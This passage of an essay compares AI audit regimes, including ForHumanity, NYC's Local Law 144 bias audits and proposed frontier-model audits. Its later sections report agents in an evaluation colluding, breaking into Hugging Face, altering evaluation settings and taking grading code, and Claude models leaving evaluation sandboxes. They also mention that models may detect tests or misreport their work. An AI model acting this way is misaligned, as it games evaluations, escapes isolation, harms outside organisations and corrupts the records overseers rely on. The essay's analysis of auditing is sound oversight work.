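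Continuity is another concern, since contributors can leave at any time and Carrier is the only paid officer. He says weekly sessions on the EU AI Act have run since April 2021, which suggests that a core group has stayed together for years, but he has not said how many people attend.

### Company experts in JTC 21

JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, has the opposite difficulty. Companies employ many of its experts and pay for their time on the committee. This gives the committee a steady supply of specialists, but it also lets companies help write rules they will have to follow. Civil society groups struggle to keep up with years of technical meetings, and those that attend as liaison organisations have no vote.

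A volunteer can join ForHumanity far more easily than JTC 21, but JTC 21 has a stronger check on the final text. When national members rejected the draft of EN 18286 in January 2026, its drafters had to revise it. No outside group can vote down a ForHumanity scheme. A regulator could refuse to approve one, but ForHumanity can still offer it.

### The case for an audit standards board

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that AI auditing needs a permanent body to set and revise its standards. They note that ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained new kinds of input and output within a year, so a fixed standard would soon have been out of date. They also think competing standards cause confusion and companies cannot credibly write their own. They draw on examples such as accounting standards boards, which keep issuing guidance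 as new problems arise.

The paper does not discuss ForHumanity, but ForHumanity has tried to build something similar. It audits the process behind a system as well as the product, as Manheim and colleagues recommend, and it credentials individual auditors, which they suggest a board might do.

Manheim and colleagues want a board to be independent of the companies under audit and to involve people affected by AI systems at every stage of its work. ForHumanity does reasonably well on independence, since nothing in its published rules gives audited companies control over the criteria, although its donors are unknown. Its open membership allows affected people to take part, but Manheim and colleagues want them represented, which takes active recruitment. They also call for continuous updating, and ForHumanity has a procedure for this but hardly any money to pay for it.

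ForHumanity's biggest shortfall is in support from others. Manheim and colleagues think a board can succeed only with the backing of AI companies, auditors and regulators. No regulator is known to have approved a ForHumanity scheme, and even BABL AI, which uses ForHumanity's credential, wrote its own criteria. Without that support, ForHumanity's schemes risk adding to the proliferation of standards that Manheim and colleagues complain about.

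ForHumanity insists on criteria with a yes-or-no answer, whereas Manheim and colleagues favour standards based on principles, with detailed rules that auditors can adapt. They warn that companies tend to move as close as they can to a numerical limit. For example, a company whose hiring tool must meet a fairness threshold of 70% might aim just above it. ForHumanity could reply that a firm rule is easier to enforce than a principle, and Manheim and colleagues concede that some rules and minimum standards are necessary.

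Manheim and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They do not show that a board would make AI audits more accurate, and they admit that it would not by itself prevent industry from capturing the rules. They also leave open who should pay for it. One option is a levy like the one American listed companies have had to pay since 2002 to support their accounting standards board. This would let ForHumanity, or a successor, maintain its criteria without depending on exam and licence fees, but only a government could impose it.

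## What a passed audit does not show

A company can pass an audit honestly and still leave the public with a false idea of how fair or safe its AI system is. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), compared this to greenwashing because the company takes credit for an audit without real scrutiny. They blamed the way audits are set up. A vague standard lets a company present almost any finding as a pass. A narrow scope may cover the software but not how staff use its output. An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to interpret both generously.

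Manheim and colleagues warn that current approaches to AI audit standards "can be actively harmful". ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* calls fairness audits "legitimation theater". These criticisms are of AI auditing in general, so applying them to ForHumanity is an inference. ForHumanity's public yes-or-no criteria address the problem of vague standards well. They address scope and conflicts of interest less well, because the audited company proposes the boundaries of its own audit and pays the auditor.

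### The impact ratio under Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of these concerns because it has required audits since July 2023 and researchers have studied the results. Employers must get a yearly bias audit of their hiring software, post a summary of the audit on their websites, and notify candidates.

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the most selected group. Suppose the Irish retailer from the earlier example also hires in New York, and its software selects 40% of men and 30% of women. The men's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.40 = 1, and the women's is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

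American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The retailer's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The retailer must publish the figure and can then keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that some news outlets had wrongly told readers that companies would have to prove their software free of bias.

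The ratio also depends on whom the auditor counts. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found that many lacked demographic data. They calculated that the tools' ratios could often fall below four-fifths once the people missing from the data were counted.

For example, in a hypothetical audit of 200 men and 200 women, 80 men and 68 women advance. The rates are 40% and 34%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.85. Another 100 applicants do not state their sex, and 20 of them advance. If all 100 were women, the women's rate would be 88 out of 300, or about 29%, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. This is an extreme assumption, but the published figures would not rule it out.

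For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could therefore favour one group heavily and still report a ratio close to 1. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules leave much to the auditor, including how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

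### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

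The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that replied to them, 23 said the law did not apply. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

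Of the 386 published impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A bad ratio can help someone who sues the employer, so a lawyer may advise that a fine of up to $1,500 a day for not posting is the smaller risk. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but the figures they found are what one would expect if employers were doing so.

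In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*.

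The department depended on complaints and received two in two years. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that operators at the city's helpline correctly directed three of the 12 test calls made by the Comptroller's staff. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI and the vendors that publish such pages have an interest in stricter enforcement, but the figures come from the Comptroller.

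### What ForHumanity would add in New York

The city's law sets no fairness threshold. ForHumanity's procurement guidance would require the retailer's own ethics committee to set one. The software's ratio of 0.75 would fail if the committee chose 80% but pass if it chose 70%.

ForHumanity's certification schemes also require continued monitoring and a record of the remaining risk. The definition of the audit's target must not mislead the public, so an auditor has grounds to object if the retailer leaves out awkward data. Local Law 144 covers only race and sex, whereas ForHumanity also has a scheme for disability access.

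ForHumanity audits are voluntary, and a company does not have to publish a letter of non-compliance unless local law requires it. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company without a ForHumanity certificate failed an audit or never asked for one. A public register of every completed audit, including failures, would largely solve this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository for audits required by law, and ForHumanity could make reporting to one a condition of its licences.

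ForHumanity may already have influenced the New York audits through its credential. BABL AI, whose auditors hold the credential, produced about 16% of the published reports, according to AI Audits USA. Comparing those reports with other firms' would be a fair way to learn what the training adds.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Lam and colleagues would accept an auditor paid by the client only with strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. ForHumanity has several, including clear criteria, auditors' liability for false verdicts and limits on consulting.

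Evidence from pollution control suggests that clear rules are not enough to make audits reliable. Wright and colleagues cite research in which outside auditors supplied false data, including a field experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) in Gujarat, India. Factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck their readings. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

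The legal limits in Gujarat were as clear as any criterion ForHumanity could write, and auditors still misreported. The comparison is inexact because an AI auditor has more to lose if it can really be held liable. But ForHumanity has not changed who chooses and pays the auditor. It can inspect licensees' working papers, much like the rechecks in Gujarat, but it probably can't afford to do this often.

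### What documents miss in frontier models

Even an honest company and an impartial auditor can misjudge whether a frontier AI model is dangerous. A developer's records might show that a new model scored below the danger threshold on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. An auditor can confirm that the test took place and that the right committee discussed it. This doesn't establish that the test was good enough, because the model might have done much better with more time, different instructions or extra tools.

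A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, in which case a good score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. If a model misreports its own work, it can corrupt the records the auditor relies on. The auditor would then need to run tests, but ordinary tests may not be enough if the model can recognise them. It helps if the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings and how the developer trained it.

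*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits with this kind of access. Auditors would interview staff and check a developer's safety and security claims against confidential information, including model internals, training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power. They could choose their own measures instead of only validating the tests the company selected. To protect its secrets, a company could, for example, show some material only on site to a few auditors under strict confidentiality agreements.

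The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any company deception serious enough to affect the audit's conclusions.

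A ForHumanity audit would probably rank low on this scale because it relies heavily on the client's records, although its auditors can carry out technical tests where a criterion calls for them. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so it should lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. A ForHumanity certificate, by contrast, normally lasts a year, unless the system changes significantly or the certification body chooses to withdraw it.

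Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and any audit built on binary criteria runs that risk. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they too have an interest in how auditing is defined. The two highest assurance levels they propose are still research goals, whereas a company can use ForHumanity's criteria today.

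### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 shows what each kind of audit might catch. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

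A criteria audit could have examined three of the safeguards involved:

- **Isolation.** A criterion could require that agents under test cannot reach outside systems or one another. ForHumanity's manual allows physical testing, so an auditor could try the connections instead of accepting a network diagram.
- **Monitoring.** The auditor could ask for logs of the agents' communications and check that unusual traffic alerts a named person.
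- **Incident response.** The company could have to show who has the authority to stop a test, how quickly they can do it and who must warn an outside victim.

Whether such an audit would have prevented the break-in depends on how the agents got out. An auditor can easily find an open connection, but is less likely to find a weakness that nobody has thought of. The answer is clearer for a similar set of incidents at Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. In its own assessment in September, Anthropic attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration, which a careful compliance auditor should find.

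Documents would not have shown what the agents would do given the opportunity. Someone had to test whether they would cooperate, look for the scoring rules and attack an outside company to get them. Testing one agent at a time might have missed this behavior, since the agents acted as a group. The altered settings also mean that an auditor would have to establish that no agent had tampered with stored evaluation results before relying on them.

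The break-in happened during an internal evaluation, and a certificate for a product that customers use would not normally cover the computers on which the developer tests its next model. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

### Governance duties and ForHumanity's scope

ForHumanity could fairly reply that most of its work concerns systems already in use, such as hiring software, where discrimination and misuse of personal data are more pressing than a mass break-in by agents. Its project list has no scheme named for general-purpose or frontier models. The closest is a project on language models and "digital workers", which began in January 2024. In it, ForHumanity identifies particular uses of these models and the risks each poses to people, and tells companies to combine the general governance scheme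 with whichever legal scheme applies.

This suits a bank that wants to certify a customer service chatbot. It suits the underlying model less well, because the model's developer also has to know what it could do outside any intended use. The project's description contains no requirement to test for dangerous capabilities.

Governance still matters for frontier developers. Someone has to be responsible for isolating a test, and a board can't act on a failed safeguard it never hears about. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026, is largely about such arrangements. As Mascellino describes it, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee all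 of this. Most of that structure is similar to what ForHumanity's criteria require.

The companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also doesn't define who may do the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it sets no qualifications, no test of independence and no rules for conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai runs the audit firm Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment, but the criticism is sound. ForHumanity already has rules on all three, but the accord doesn't require anyone to use them and gives ForHumanity no role.

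A firm with only ForHumanity's training would also lack some of the expertise a frontier audit needs. Desai argues that such audits require both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to examine controls. One recent American product combines an accountants' examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. ForHumanity's auditors could contribute to the work on controls, probably alongside a specialist testing organisation.

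Illinois has gone further than the accord. SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). ForHumanity has campaigned for this kind of compulsory audit, but its list of projects does not yet include a scheme for the Illinois law.
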